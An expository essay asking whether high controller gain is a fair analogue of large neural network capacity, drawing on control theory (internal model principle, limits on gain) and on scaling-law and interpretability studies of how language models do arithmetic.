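# Where the comparison between feedback gain and neural network capacity fails

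## Gain, capacity and the comparison between them

In control theory, the gain of a feedback controller is the factor by which it multiplies a measured error to produce a corrective action. In machine learning, the capacity of a neural network is the richness of the set of functions it can represent, and the number of parameters is commonly used as a rough proxy. A controller with high gain can keep its error small without containing a model of whatever disturbs the system. By analogy, a large neural network might perform well by using a huge stock of learned rules of thumb, without containing a model of how the world works. If that is right, good performance is weak evidence that a system contains a model.

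### One plant and three ways to control it

Control engineers call the thing under control the plant. A very simple one is enough to show most of what matters here:

x' = −x + u + d

Let x be the deviation of a room's temperature from the thermostat's setting, and x' its rate of change. The control u is the heating or cooling. The disturbance d is an outside influence, such as a draught, that pushes x away from its target. The target is x = 0, so the error, target minus measured value, is e = −x. The term −x means that the deviation dies away if left alone.

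Open-loop control does not use the measured error. A designer who expects a constant disturbance of 0.8 sets u = −0.8. If the disturbance is actually 1, x settles at 0.2 and stays there, because u does not change in response to the error.

In a closed loop the measured error affects the next action. The simplest closed loop is u = ke = −kx, where k is the gain. Substituting this into the plant gives x' = −(1 + k)x + d, and for a constant d the deviation settles at d/(1 + k). With d = 1, a gain of 9 leaves a deviation of 0.1 and a gain of 99 leaves 0.01. No finite gain eliminates the deviation, because holding x at zero takes a steady input of u = −d, and this controller's output is zero when the error is zero.

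A controller with memory avoids this problem. Let z be the running total of the error, so that z' = e, and let u = ke + cz, where c is a second gain. The system can come to rest only when z stops changing, which requires the error to be zero. At that point, cz exactly cancels d. Modest gains such as k = 1 and c = 1 are enough. Adding a term for the error's rate of change gives the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which most feedback loops in practice still use, as Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026) note in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*.

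### The internal model principle

The running total succeeds where the plain multiplier fails because it gives the controller a copy of whatever generates the disturbance. Constant disturbances are the solutions of d' = 0, and when the error is zero, the controller's memory obeys the same equation, z' = 0.

Control theorists call the generating equations the exosystem. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, write it as w' = s(w) and let the starting value range over a bounded set, so that the exosystem represents a family of signals. The equation w' = 0 generates constants, and the pair w₁' = w₂, w₂' = −ω²w₁ generates sinusoids of a fixed frequency ω with any amplitude and phase. In control theory, an internal model is a part of the controller that can generate the exosystem's signals when the error is zero. Each internal model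 is specific to one family of signals. If the draught in the example swings as d = sin t, the controller with k = 1 and c = 1 leaves an oscillation of amplitude 0.5, slightly larger than the 0.45 that remains with the memory removed.

Exact regulation means that the error tends to zero for every signal in the stated class (much of the literature calls this "asymptotic" regulation). Practical regulation means that the error ends up within a chosen tolerance. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) defines practical regulation more precisely: the designer can make the final bound on the error any positive number by tuning the controller. The plain multiplier meets this standard on the thermostat plant. If the disturbance never exceeds D in size, the deviation ends up within D/(1 + k), so a tolerance of ε requires only k ≥ D/ε − 1. The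 disturbance need not be constant, sinusoidal or the solution of any known equation.

Under the internal model principle, exact regulation can survive changes in the plant only if the controller uses error feedback and contains a copy of the exosystem's dynamics. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham, who established the linear version in the 1970s, required "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals" in the feedback path. The theorem has further formal conditions, but it depends largely on the regulation being exact and surviving changes in the plant.

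In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) writes that error feedback alone can reduce the final tracking error, but only with high loop gain, meaning high amplification around the whole circuit of controller and plant. Adding an internal model removes the error entirely, despite reasonable changes in the plant's parameters, and requires only moderate gain. However, the controller is then more complicated and is fitted to particular signals.

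Some controllers combine gain with an internal model. *Output Regulation by Postprocessing Internal Models for a Class of Multivariable Nonlinear Systems* (2021) simulates a controller with a five-dimensional linear internal model. In one case, the model can generate the required signal and the error vanishes. In another, no linear model of that size can generate the signal and some error persists, but raising the gain from 5 to 8 to 10 reduces it. Gain can therefore compensate for a missing or incorrect model if some error is acceptable.

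### Capacity, heuristics and world models

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of data. A network with more capacity can fit more complicated patterns in that data. Deep networks with very large capacity often generalise well, as *Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinearly Parameterized Adaptive Control and Prediction* (2019) notes, even though classical statistics predicted that they would fit noise and fail on new examples.

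One account is that a network uses its capacity to store heuristics, which are learned rules that each give the right output on a limited pattern of inputs. The online essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* gives examples such as a lookup from the Eiffel Tower to Paris, or a rule that adds evidence for "dog" when features for dog ears and a dog snout are both active. The essay, which labels the idea as theorising, describes scaling as acquiring more heuristics and more ways to combine them.

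A crude version for the thermostat is a table that divides the range of x into narrow bands and stores one push for each, such as u = −2.5 between 0.2 and 0.3, u = −3.5 between 0.3 and 0.4, and so on. With enough bands, the table can imitate a controller of gain 10 to any desired accuracy. Gain and capacity are separate quantities here. Capacity is the number of bands, and gain is how steeply the stored pushes change across them, so a table with a million bands can still have a low gain.

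Félix-Arredondo and colleagues make the same separation exact. They restate the classical fact that a sampled PID controller is a recurrent neural network, here with a fixed memory and three trainable weights that correspond one-to-one to the three gains. Raising a gain changes the size of an existing weight, while raising capacity adds new ones. In their measurements on a nonlinear plant with a one-step-ahead cost, the added weights reduce the cost by at most 5.88% relative to the best PID controller. Extra features help only if they correlate with the part of the best action that no PID controller can express. Added capacity in their setting therefore does something that no choice of the three gains could do, which is a first reason to be careful with the comparison.

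A world model, in machine learning, is an approximation of how the environment's state changes in response to actions. It differs from the internal model of control theory, as the thermostat shows. The thermostat's memory z contains a copy of d' = 0 but nothing about how the room responds to heating, so it is an internal model but not a world model. A component that predicts x' = −x + u is a fair world model of the undisturbed room, but it is not an internal model of the exosystem because it cannot generate the disturbance.

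Even where the internal model principle applies, it may guarantee less than a world model, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to extend it to neural networks. The online post *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* examines whether the principle can show that effective optimisers must contain world models, and concludes that it falls well short. The model in the theorem matches the environment only while the system is already in its desired states. The match is also merely correlational. Two accurate clocks in different towns match in this sense, but moving the hands of one does not affect the other. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) objects that the principle's definition of a model is so permissive that it covers systems that use no model at all, and argues that a genuine model must make predictions that represent variables in its target.

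### The comparison as an argument

With these terms the comparison takes the following form.

1. A feedback controller with a high enough gain keeps its error within any chosen tolerance, and it contains no model of the disturbance.
2. A neural network with enough capacity brings its loss within any chosen tolerance by means of heuristics, and it contains no world model.
3. The internal model principle makes a model necessary only where the error must vanish exactly.
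4. Therefore, once some error is tolerable, neither kind of system needs a model in order to perform well.

A search found no paper that states the whole argument, and the version above is reconstructed from two literatures. Parts of it have precedents. Li (2022), in *On Representation Learning with Feedback*, treats the training of an image-processing network on a fixed dataset as open-loop control, and a second network that estimates the first one's errors as a feedback path. By analogy with a large proportional gain, the second network's effect need only be "large enough" and does not have to match an exact target. Li stresses that the analysis is heuristic, and it concerns neither capacity nor world models. The *Seven ways* post is closer to step 3. It observes that real tracking errors never quite reach zero, and raises the possibility of counting small errors as zero and keeping the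 theorem. It expresses doubt that this works for every system, since the rounding might compound in a chaotic one. The post is concerned with how to keep the model when errors are small, whereas the comparison uses those small errors to argue that the model is unnecessary.

The bound D/(1 + k) proves Premise 1 for the thermostat, and the premise also has support for more complex plants. *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models* (Bin, Bernard and Marconi, 2019) describes an earlier design for nonlinear plants in which no component can generate the ideal control signal. In theory, raising the gains of the design's observer, which estimates unmeasured quantities, still brings performance as close to the ideal as the designer wishes, but it also causes transient peaks and amplifies noise.

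Premise 2 is weaker. It combines a claim about loss with a claim about what the network lacks, and the second does not follow from the first. *Bag of Heuristics* itself allows that a network may have a world model built out of heuristics, and concedes that a large enough bag can reproduce any behaviour. If so, finding heuristics in a network does not settle whether it has a world model. One example of a competent network without a world model would refute the claim that competence requires one, but someone has to produce that example, and the thermostat cannot substitute for it.

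Raising a network's capacity may also give it more room to keep a model, but raising k from 9 to 99 does not do this for the controller, because u = −kx has no memory at any gain. *Distilling the internal model principle part II*, another online exposition, points out that the abstract version of the theorem requires the controller to have at least as many states as the environment it faithfully copies. Capacity in this sense is a precondition for having a model, and it is a substitute for one only if we accept the comparison with gain.

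In control theory, the size of a controller's internal model may be a closer analogue of network capacity than gain is. *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems* (2021) describes a controller with a bank of oscillators tuned to multiples of the disturbance's basic frequency. The remaining root-mean-square error is inversely proportional to the number of oscillators, and the designer can add more without readjusting the high-gain part. Adding oscillators reduces the error, much as enlarging a network does, because it gives the controller a fuller internal model.

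None of this fully refutes the argument. Tolerating some error is often the only reasonable course, since Bin, Astolfi and Marconi show that in some nonlinear problems no smooth, finite-dimensional controller can achieve exact regulation robustly. The open question is whether the network's small loss is enough like the controller's small error, and the likeness may fail in three places.

Gain and heuristics get their values in different ways. An engineer can choose the gain k with the loop closed and watch how the plant responds. Training on a fixed dataset sets a network's heuristics by how well they fit recorded examples, and a good fit does not guarantee good control. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) reports that, in simulation, some neural controllers with high test accuracy failed to stabilise the system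 they were trained for.

The guarantees also differ. The bound D/(1 + k) covers every disturbance up to size D, whatever its shape. A low average loss covers inputs like those in the training data, but it gives no comparable guarantee under distribution shift, where the data the network receives in use differ from the training data.

The last difference is whether the system can correct errors while it runs. The thermostat's controller measures x continually, and each deviation changes the next push. A network that classifies a photograph receives no signal when it is wrong, so the error doesn't affect its next answer. However, this difference depends on how people use the network. The table of stored pushes reads x just as the proportional controller does, so inside that loop its mistakes do affect its next push.

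## How a higher gain reduces error, and what limits it

Under the proportional controller u = −kx, the thermostat plant x' = −x + u + d becomes

x' = −(1 + k)x + d

If d is constant and the deviation starts at x₀, the solution is

x(t) = d/(1 + k) + (x₀ − d/(1 + k))e^(−(1 + k)t)

The second term dies away and leaves the steady deviation d/(1 + k). A higher gain also makes the room settle sooner, because the exponent contains the same factor 1 + k. With time in seconds, the plant on its own has a time constant of one second, and a gain of 9 shortens it to a tenth of a second. (Real rooms are far slower, but only the ratios between times matter here.)

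Once the room has settled, the controller's push is u = −kd/(1 + k), which cancels 90% of the draught at a gain of 9 and 99% at a gain of 99. The controller's only information about the size of the draught is the measured deviation, so some deviation has to remain.

### The same gain works on many disturbances

Now let the draught swing as d = sin ωt. Substituting x = a sin ωt + b cos ωt and matching the sine and cosine terms gives a = (1 + k)/((1 + k)² + ω²) and b = −ω/((1 + k)² + ω²). The deviation therefore swings with amplitude

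1/√((1 + k)² + ω²)

| Disturbance of size 1 | No control | k = 9 | k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| ω = 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| ω = 10 | 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| ω = 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0071 |

A gain of k leaves about the same deviation, 1/(1 + k), for every disturbance of size 1 whose frequency is well below 1 + k. The gain does little about faster disturbances, but the room's slow response already smooths those out. Because the plant is linear, the responses to several disturbances add up, so a mixture of frequencies needs no separate treatment.

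The bound D/(1 + k) holds for disturbances of any shape up to size D, which follows from the sign of x'. Whenever x is above D/(1 + k), the term (1 + k)x is larger than d, so x' is negative and x falls. By the same argument, x rises whenever it is below −D/(1 + k). The designer needs to know D and the tolerance, whereas the open-loop designer needed to know d itself.

### Integral action removes the constant error

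Integral action is the engineers' name for the memory z introduced earlier, with z' = −x and u = −kx + cz. Differentiating the plant equation and substituting for u' gives

x'' + (1 + k)x' + cx = d'

The disturbance now affects the deviation only through its rate of change, d'. A constant draught has d' = 0, so for positive k and c the deviation decays to zero and the memory settles at z = −d/c. The integrator is the internal model of a constant, so it can hold the value that cancels the draught even when the deviation is zero.

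A draught that grows steadily, d = rt, falls outside this model and leaves a deviation of r/c. The memory still reduces the deviation when the signal is nearly constant. With k = c = 1, the slow oscillation d = sin 0.1t leaves a deviation with amplitude 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the same k without the memory.

The result also holds for nonlinear plants. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, prove that if the control signal and the error both settle to constant values, the error must be zero, because a constant nonzero error would make the running total, and so the control signal, grow forever. The proof assumes that the system settles, which the designer must ensure separately. Without integral action, a designer could add a fixed amount, calculated in advance, to the control signal, but this requires knowing exactly how the plant responds to a constant input. Operators of early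 controllers adjusted that amount by hand.

Integral action is also a kind of high gain. For an error that oscillates at frequency ω, the running total has 1/ω times the error's amplitude, so the integral term amplifies the error by c/ω, which grows without limit as ω approaches zero. Stanford University's lecture notes *Integral action* describe this as infinite loop gain at zero frequency. The gain is enormous only at the frequencies that the model covers, which helps explain why Wonham writes that perfect tracking requires only moderate *average* loop gain.

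The boundary between gain and an internal model is therefore less sharp than it looks. With a leaky memory, z' = −0.01z − x, and again k = c = 1, the deviation for d = 1 settles at 1/102, just as it would under a proportional controller with a gain of 101. The leaky memory is a close but inexact copy of d' = 0, so it achieves practical but not exact regulation.

Industry seldom relies on proportional gain alone. Åström and Murray cite a survey of controllers for more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4% used proportional and integral action, 3.7% added derivative action and 1.9% used advanced control. A proportional–integral controller does not predict the plant's future state, so most of these controllers had no world model. But at least 98% of them used integral action, which is an internal model of a constant. The survey is therefore good evidence that feedback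 can work without a world model, but not that gain can work without any model.

### Delay puts a ceiling on gain

*Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists two bad properties of feedback: it may cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system. Neither appears in the calculations above because they assume a perfect, instantaneous thermometer.

Suppose instead that each reading arrives 0.1 seconds late. The closed loop is then

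x'(t) = −x(t) − kx(t − 0.1) + d

The formula d/(1 + k) still gives the steady deviation, provided that the room settles. The highest gain at which it does so is the one at which an oscillation can just sustain itself. As an oscillation of frequency ω travels round the loop, the room shrinks it by a factor of √(1 + ω²) and holds it back by an angle of arctan ω. The late reading holds it back by a further 0.1ω, and the controller multiplies it by k and reverses its sign. If the two lags add up to half a turn, the reversed push arrives in step with the oscillation and feeds it. The limit is therefore at

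arctan ω + 0.1ω = π and k = √(1 + ω²)

The first equation gives ω ≈ 16.3 radians per second, and the second then gives k ≈ 16.35. Above that gain, the oscillation grows. For d = 1, the steady deviation under proportional control must therefore stay above 1/17.35, or about 0.058. A designer would keep the gain well below the limit, because oscillations near it take a long time to fade. Half the maximum gain leaves a deviation of about 0.11. Halving the delay roughly doubles the largest stable gain, to about 32. Even a controller that adjusts its own gain must stay below the limit for the loop to settle.

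NPTEL's *Module 4 : Feedback controller*, part of an Indian engineering course, applies this standard method to a first-order process with a delay, under the name "Bode stability criterion". Nesimioglu and Soylemez, in *A simple derivation of all stabilizing proportional controllers*, derive the full set of stabilising gains for plants of this type.

A loop's gain can be limited even without a pure delay. One of Åström and Murray's examples amounts to three copies of the thermostat plant in series. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 give steady errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 after a unit change in the target, with more oscillation at each higher gain. The loop becomes unstable at a gain of 8 because, at ω = √3, each stage makes the oscillation lag by 60 degrees and halves its amplitude, so the three together make it lag by 180 degrees and reduce its amplitude to 1/8. Since a steady error of 1/9 would require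 a gain of 8, proportional control of this plant cannot bring the error that low.

Integral action gets round the ceiling for constant disturbances. With the 0.1-second delay and k = c = 1, the loop's behaviour is a sum of terms e^(st), where s solves

(s + 1)(s + e^(−0.1s)) = 0

All the solutions have negative real parts, so the error still decays to zero. This controller remains stable for any delay below π/2 (about 1.57) seconds.

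Premise 1 of the comparison, that enough gain brings the error within any chosen tolerance, therefore needs a qualification. With a 0.1-second delay and d = 1, no proportional controller can reduce the steady deviation to 0.01. A controller with modest gains and a memory can, even if the memory leaks slightly.

### Sensor noise

Let the thermometer read x + n, where n is its error. The closed loop becomes

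x' = −(1 + k)x − kn + d

If the thermometer misreads by a constant n, feedback with gain k shifts the room temperature by −kn/(1 + k). Feedback acts on the reading, so it can control the temperature only as accurately as the thermometer measures it. If the thermometer reads half a degree too high, a high gain holds the room almost half a degree too cold, and integral action makes the error exactly half a degree.

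Fast noise mostly affects the heater. At frequencies far above 1 + k, the push swings by about k times the noise. At a gain of 99, a fast flicker of 0.01 degrees in the reading makes the push swing by nearly ±1, which is about the size of the push needed to cancel the disturbance d = 1.

Noise alone can make the best gain finite. White noise has equal strength at all frequencies, and if its intensity is N it adds k²N/(2(1 + k)) to the variance of x. For d = 1 and N = 0.001, the mean squared deviation is

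1/(1 + k)² + 0.0005k²/(1 + k)

The root-mean-square error is 0.12 at a gain of 9, reaches its minimum of about 0.10 near a gain of 15, and rises to 0.22 at a gain of 99. Derivative action also amplifies noise, because it predicts the error by extrapolating the measured signal along a straight line. Åström and Murray give this as one reason few controllers use derivative action.

Control theorists state the general conflict with two functions of frequency. Let L be the combined effect of controller and plant on a signal that travels once round the loop. The sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without it, and the complementary sensitivity T = L/(1 + L) measures how strongly sensor noise reaches the output. S and T always add up to 1, so they cannot both be smaller than 1/2 at the same frequency (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, *Fundamental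 Limitations in Filtering and Control*, 1997). Designers usually make L large at low frequencies and small at high ones, which Chen calls loop shaping in *Principles of Feedback Design*. This works well if the disturbances are slow and the noise is fast.

### Plants that first move the wrong way

Some plants limit gain because their first response to a push is in the wrong direction. Imagine a heater whose fan blows cold air out of the ducts before any warm air arrives. A simple model of such behaviour is

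P(s) = (1 − s)/(1 + s)²

where P(s) is the plant's transfer function, the ratio of output to input for signals of the form e^(st). Under proportional control, the solutions of s² + (2 − k)s + 1 + k = 0 determine whether the loop settles, and it does so only for gains below 2. The steady deviation for d = 1 therefore stays above 1/3. At higher gains the controller responds to the initial cooling by turning up the heater, which blows out more cold air.

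Minimum-phase plants do not show this behaviour. A linear plant without delay is minimum phase if its transfer function has no zeros (values of s at which it vanishes) with a positive real part. The plant above has a zero at s = 1. Chen illustrates the effect of such a zero with the plant (s − 2)/(s + 1)², whose output tends to zero even though the input, e^(2t), grows without limit. High gain drives the input towards the one that would hold the output exactly on target, and in a plant like this that input can grow without bound.

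A more sophisticated linear controller cannot remove this limit. Seron and colleagues derive a lower bound on the peak of S for any plant with such a zero. If the zero is at s = 1, the bound implies that reducing the effect of all disturbances up to 1 radian per second to a tenth must magnify the effect of disturbances at some higher frequency at least tenfold.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

Minimum-phase plants usually involve a trade-off between frequencies as well. Hendrik Bode found the underlying result in the 1940s while studying feedback amplifiers. In its best-known form it reads

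∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0

At frequencies where feedback reduces the effect of disturbances, ln|S| is negative, and feedback must amplify disturbances at other frequencies to compensate. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

The formula holds only if the closed loop is stable, L has no unstable poles (a pole is a value of s at which L becomes infinite), and L has at least two more poles than zeros, so that it falls off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, explains the last condition geometrically. At some frequency, L for such a loop comes within a distance of 1 from the point −1, where |1 + L| is below 1 and |S| is above 1. If L has unstable poles, the integral equals π times their sum, and amplification has to outweigh reduction.

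The ideal thermostat falls outside these conditions. Its loop, L = k/(s + 1), has one pole and no zeros, and the general formula in Seron and colleagues gives an integral of −πk/2. |S| is below 1 at every frequency, so no entry in the table above gets worse as the gain rises. *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the integral to the difference in speed between the closed loop and the open loop. Here the closed loop decays at a rate of 1 + k and the open loop at 1, and the integral is −π/2 times the difference.

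This exemption disappears in more realistic models. If the heater has its own lag, L gains a second pole and the integral becomes zero. A delay in the reading has the same effect. Chen notes that in digital control the trade-off arises even for a plant like the thermostat, because a digital controller holds its control signal constant between samples.

With the 0.1-second delay and a gain of 9, the controlled room responds to disturbances near 14 radians per second about 2.5 times as strongly as the uncontrolled room. Raising the gain to 14 lowers the steady deviation from 0.1 to 0.067 but raises the worst amplification to about 8.

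The integral alone does not force such a peak, because slight amplification over a huge range of frequencies could also satisfy it. Seron and colleagues show that real designs cannot rely on this, because sensor noise and errors in the plant model make designers reduce L beyond some frequency. That leaves only a limited range in which S can be much above 1.

Bode's integral weights all frequencies equally, whether or not disturbances occur there. If draughts are mostly slow, it is worth accepting amplification at 14 radians per second to improve accuracy at low frequencies. However, the designer is then making an assumption about how fast the disturbances vary. Because it concerns only their speed, this assumption is much weaker than assuming an exosystem, but it means that high gain in a realistic loop does require some information about the disturbances.

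### Gain against internal models

Lorenzo Marconi and Laurent Praly compared the two approaches in their 2008 work on practical regulation of nonlinear systems. High-gain feedback handles a wide range of signals, but it is sensitive to noise and works only for plants that meet certain conditions.

For the thermostat without delay, with d = 1 and the white noise used above, the best proportional controller has a root-mean-square deviation of about 0.10. The integral controller with k = c = 1 has a deviation of 0.022, because the integrator cancels the constant draught and the low gain lets in little noise. If the draught changes to d = sin t, the ranking reverses. Ignoring noise, the integral controller allows swings of 0.5, while a proportional gain of 15 limits them to 0.06. The designer could add an oscillator tuned to ω = 1, and more for other frequencies, but would have to know which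 frequencies to include.

Instability is the limit on gain that matters most for the comparison with neural networks. Past a point that the designer can calculate, raising the gain makes a working controller drive the room into growing oscillations. Adding parameters has no directly equivalent effect. In the loop with the 0.1-second delay, for example, a finely divided table of stored pushes that imitates a gain of 10 keeps the room under control whether it has a thousand bands or a million, and one that imitates a gain of 20 sets the room oscillating in either case. A neural network inside a feedback loop can destabilise it if the network's output changes too steeply with the measurement, however many parameters it has. A network that only labels photographs cannot cause this instability because it is not part of a feedback loop.

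## How a larger network reduces error

A network can reduce error without feedback if it can predict the disturbance from something else. Suppose a sensor outside the room reports a number c between −1 and 1, called the context, and the draught is d = c. A lookup table divides the range of c into N equal cells and stores a push for each, equal to minus the cell's midpoint. Unlike the earlier table of pushes, which read the deviation x, this one reads only c, so it is an open-loop controller.

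Each cell is 2/N wide, so c is at most 1/N from the midpoint of its cell. The push therefore differs from the draught by at most 1/N, and under a steady draught the room settles within 1/N of its target. With a hundred cells, the worst error is 0.01, the same as with a proportional gain of 99 when d = 1.

The requirements diverge when the draught depends on more variables. Suppose it depends on wind speed, wind direction and outdoor temperature, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, and that shifting all three by at most h changes the draught by at most h. An error of 0.01 again takes 100 divisions of each range, so the table needs 100³ = 1,000,000 cells. With m variables and a tolerance of ε, it needs (1/ε)^m cells, so ten variables at the same tolerance of 0.01 would require 10²⁰ cells.

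Each cell also needs data. If all million cells are equally likely, a million random examples leave about 37% of them empty, and filling them all takes about 14 million examples on average. The controller with k = 99 has one setting, needs no examples of draughts, and works the same way however many causes a draught has.

In the room with the 0.1-second delay, no proportional controller can bring the steady deviation below 0.058. The table still achieves 0.01 there and cannot make the room oscillate, because it does not use the thermometer.

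Storing the function without using its structure takes a million cells. If the draught is the average of the three numbers, a network with three weights can represent it exactly. The comparison with gain therefore depends on whether a larger network uses its extra parameters to store more separate entries or to find the structure that makes those entries unnecessary.

### Scaling laws

Researchers measure the effect of size by training many networks and fitting a formula to their losses. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed this formula in 2022:

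loss = E + A/P^α + B/n^β

Here P is the number of parameters and n is the number of training tokens. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 that the published constants fitted the underlying data poorly. Their fit gives E ≈ 1.82, A ≈ 482, α ≈ 0.348, B ≈ 2085 and β ≈ 0.366. With n fixed at 100 billion, this fit implies the following losses.

| Parameters | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
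|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 0.197 | 2.37 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.197 | 2.17 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 0.197 | 2.09 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 0.197 | 2.05 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.197 | 2.01 |

Halving the parameter term takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, whereas a proportional controller halves its steady error by doubling 1 + k. The larger difference is that the network's loss has a floor of 2.01 when the data is fixed, no matter how many parameters are added. Ten times as much data would cut the data term to 0.085, but the constant E would remain. E covers whatever is unpredictable in the text itself and anything that networks of this kind fail to learn at any size.

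The formula describes training runs that use most tokens only once. If a developer runs out of text and repeats it, a larger network may start to memorise chance details of the data. Konwoo Kim and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a fixed set of 200 million tokens. More repetition and more parameters eventually made the loss worse. When the researchers increased a penalty on large weights to about 30 times its usual strength, the loss fell smoothly as the network grew, but towards a floor above zero. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave a lower floor, so the floor depends on the training method as well as the data.

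Heuristics might explain such curves. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* connects its account of scaling with the "quantization model", in which a network improves in discrete steps. In a simple version, the jth most useful heuristic matters for a share of inputs proportional to 1/j^(1+α), and the number of heuristics a network can store is proportional to P. The loss from the missing heuristics then falls as 1/P^α, which matches the shape of the curves.

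Under the same assumptions, if each heuristic takes a fixed number of examples to learn, n tokens are enough to learn a number of heuristics proportional to n^(1/(1+α)), and the data term should fall with an exponent of α/(1+α). For α = 0.348, that exponent is 0.26, well below the fitted 0.366. A more elaborate version might fit better, but a power law would still be weak evidence for heuristics, because the table's error also follows one, N^(−1/m), as do the errors of many other approximation methods.

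### Heuristics for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked inside four language models, with between 6 and 70 billion parameters, to find out what the parameters store for doing arithmetic. All four are transformers, which alternate two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at one position. A neuron is a single unit of an MLP.

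The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran a model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, the components with large effects form a circuit of MLPs and a few attention heads. When the researchers held the outputs of all other components at their averages, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

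In the 16 layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to compute it. Each neuron tends to respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or lies in a certain interval. None of them picks out the right answer, 158, by itself, but their small contributions combine to produce it.

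An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 selected neurons for each operator to at least one type of heuristic. On prompts where a heuristic should apply, switching off all the neurons of that type reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points. The reduction was smaller on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training examined. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) adds that, in earlier work, removing arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

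Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether Llama3-8B makes mistakes because it has too few heuristics, by comparing 50 prompts it answers correctly with 50 it gets wrong. The prompts it gets wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support. Both samples are small and the difference in support is slight, but the result counts against the simple idea that a network's errors shrink because it adds heuristics as a table adds cells.

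The 91% figure depends partly on how Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons. They defined the types of heuristic by inspecting the neurons' activity, and they matched a neuron to a heuristic if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic should cover. The models they studied read a number such as 226 as one token, and they caution that a model that reads single digits might work differently.

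### Evidence for more general methods

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more unified mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The first two were also among the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. All three models represent a number a as an angle, 2πa/T, on each of several circles with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with a straight line that tracks its size. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as on a clock face, and trigonometry supplies a way to do this:

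cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Addition modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits of the sum, shows why several circles help. A plain table for it has 10,000 entries. Suppose a network instead scores each candidate answer by cos(2πδ/T), where δ is the candidate's distance from the true sum. With only the circle of period 100, the correct answer scores 1 and the answers on either side score 0.998, so a little noise would cause a mistake. With all four circles, the correct answer scores 4 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 10, score 3.81, so the margin is about a hundred times larger.

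*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that shared waves of this kind can represent the whole table for addition modulo any p. Some small networks learn such a solution. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), models trained on modular arithmetic still worked when the researchers kept only the average and five wave components of the MLP's activity. Those components were also necessary for good performance.

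The evidence is less complete for large language models. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the representations of a and b to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a representation of a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark confirmed these stages by replacing the model's internal states with fitted circles and lines, but they could not isolate the step that combines the angles. The representation of a + b also has a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

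The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even operands can get that information from the circle of period 2. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of 4,587 important GPT-J neurons with formulas built from circles and lines, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves, but consider them only one part of a broader mechanism.

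More recent work strengthens the case for a reusable method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. The same 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Copying the internal state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February, whatever the original question.

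In the same experiment, when the model answered a month question incorrectly, copying its internal state into an addition prompt produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. A model that stored a separate answer for each month question would not produce this pattern.

Other studies find that models split arithmetic up in different ways. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. *Close enough?* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a model of errors in long additions: noise pushes a carry across a digit boundary and makes the result off by one. Such errors come from carrying out a general method imprecisely, so storing more answers would not be the natural way to fix them.

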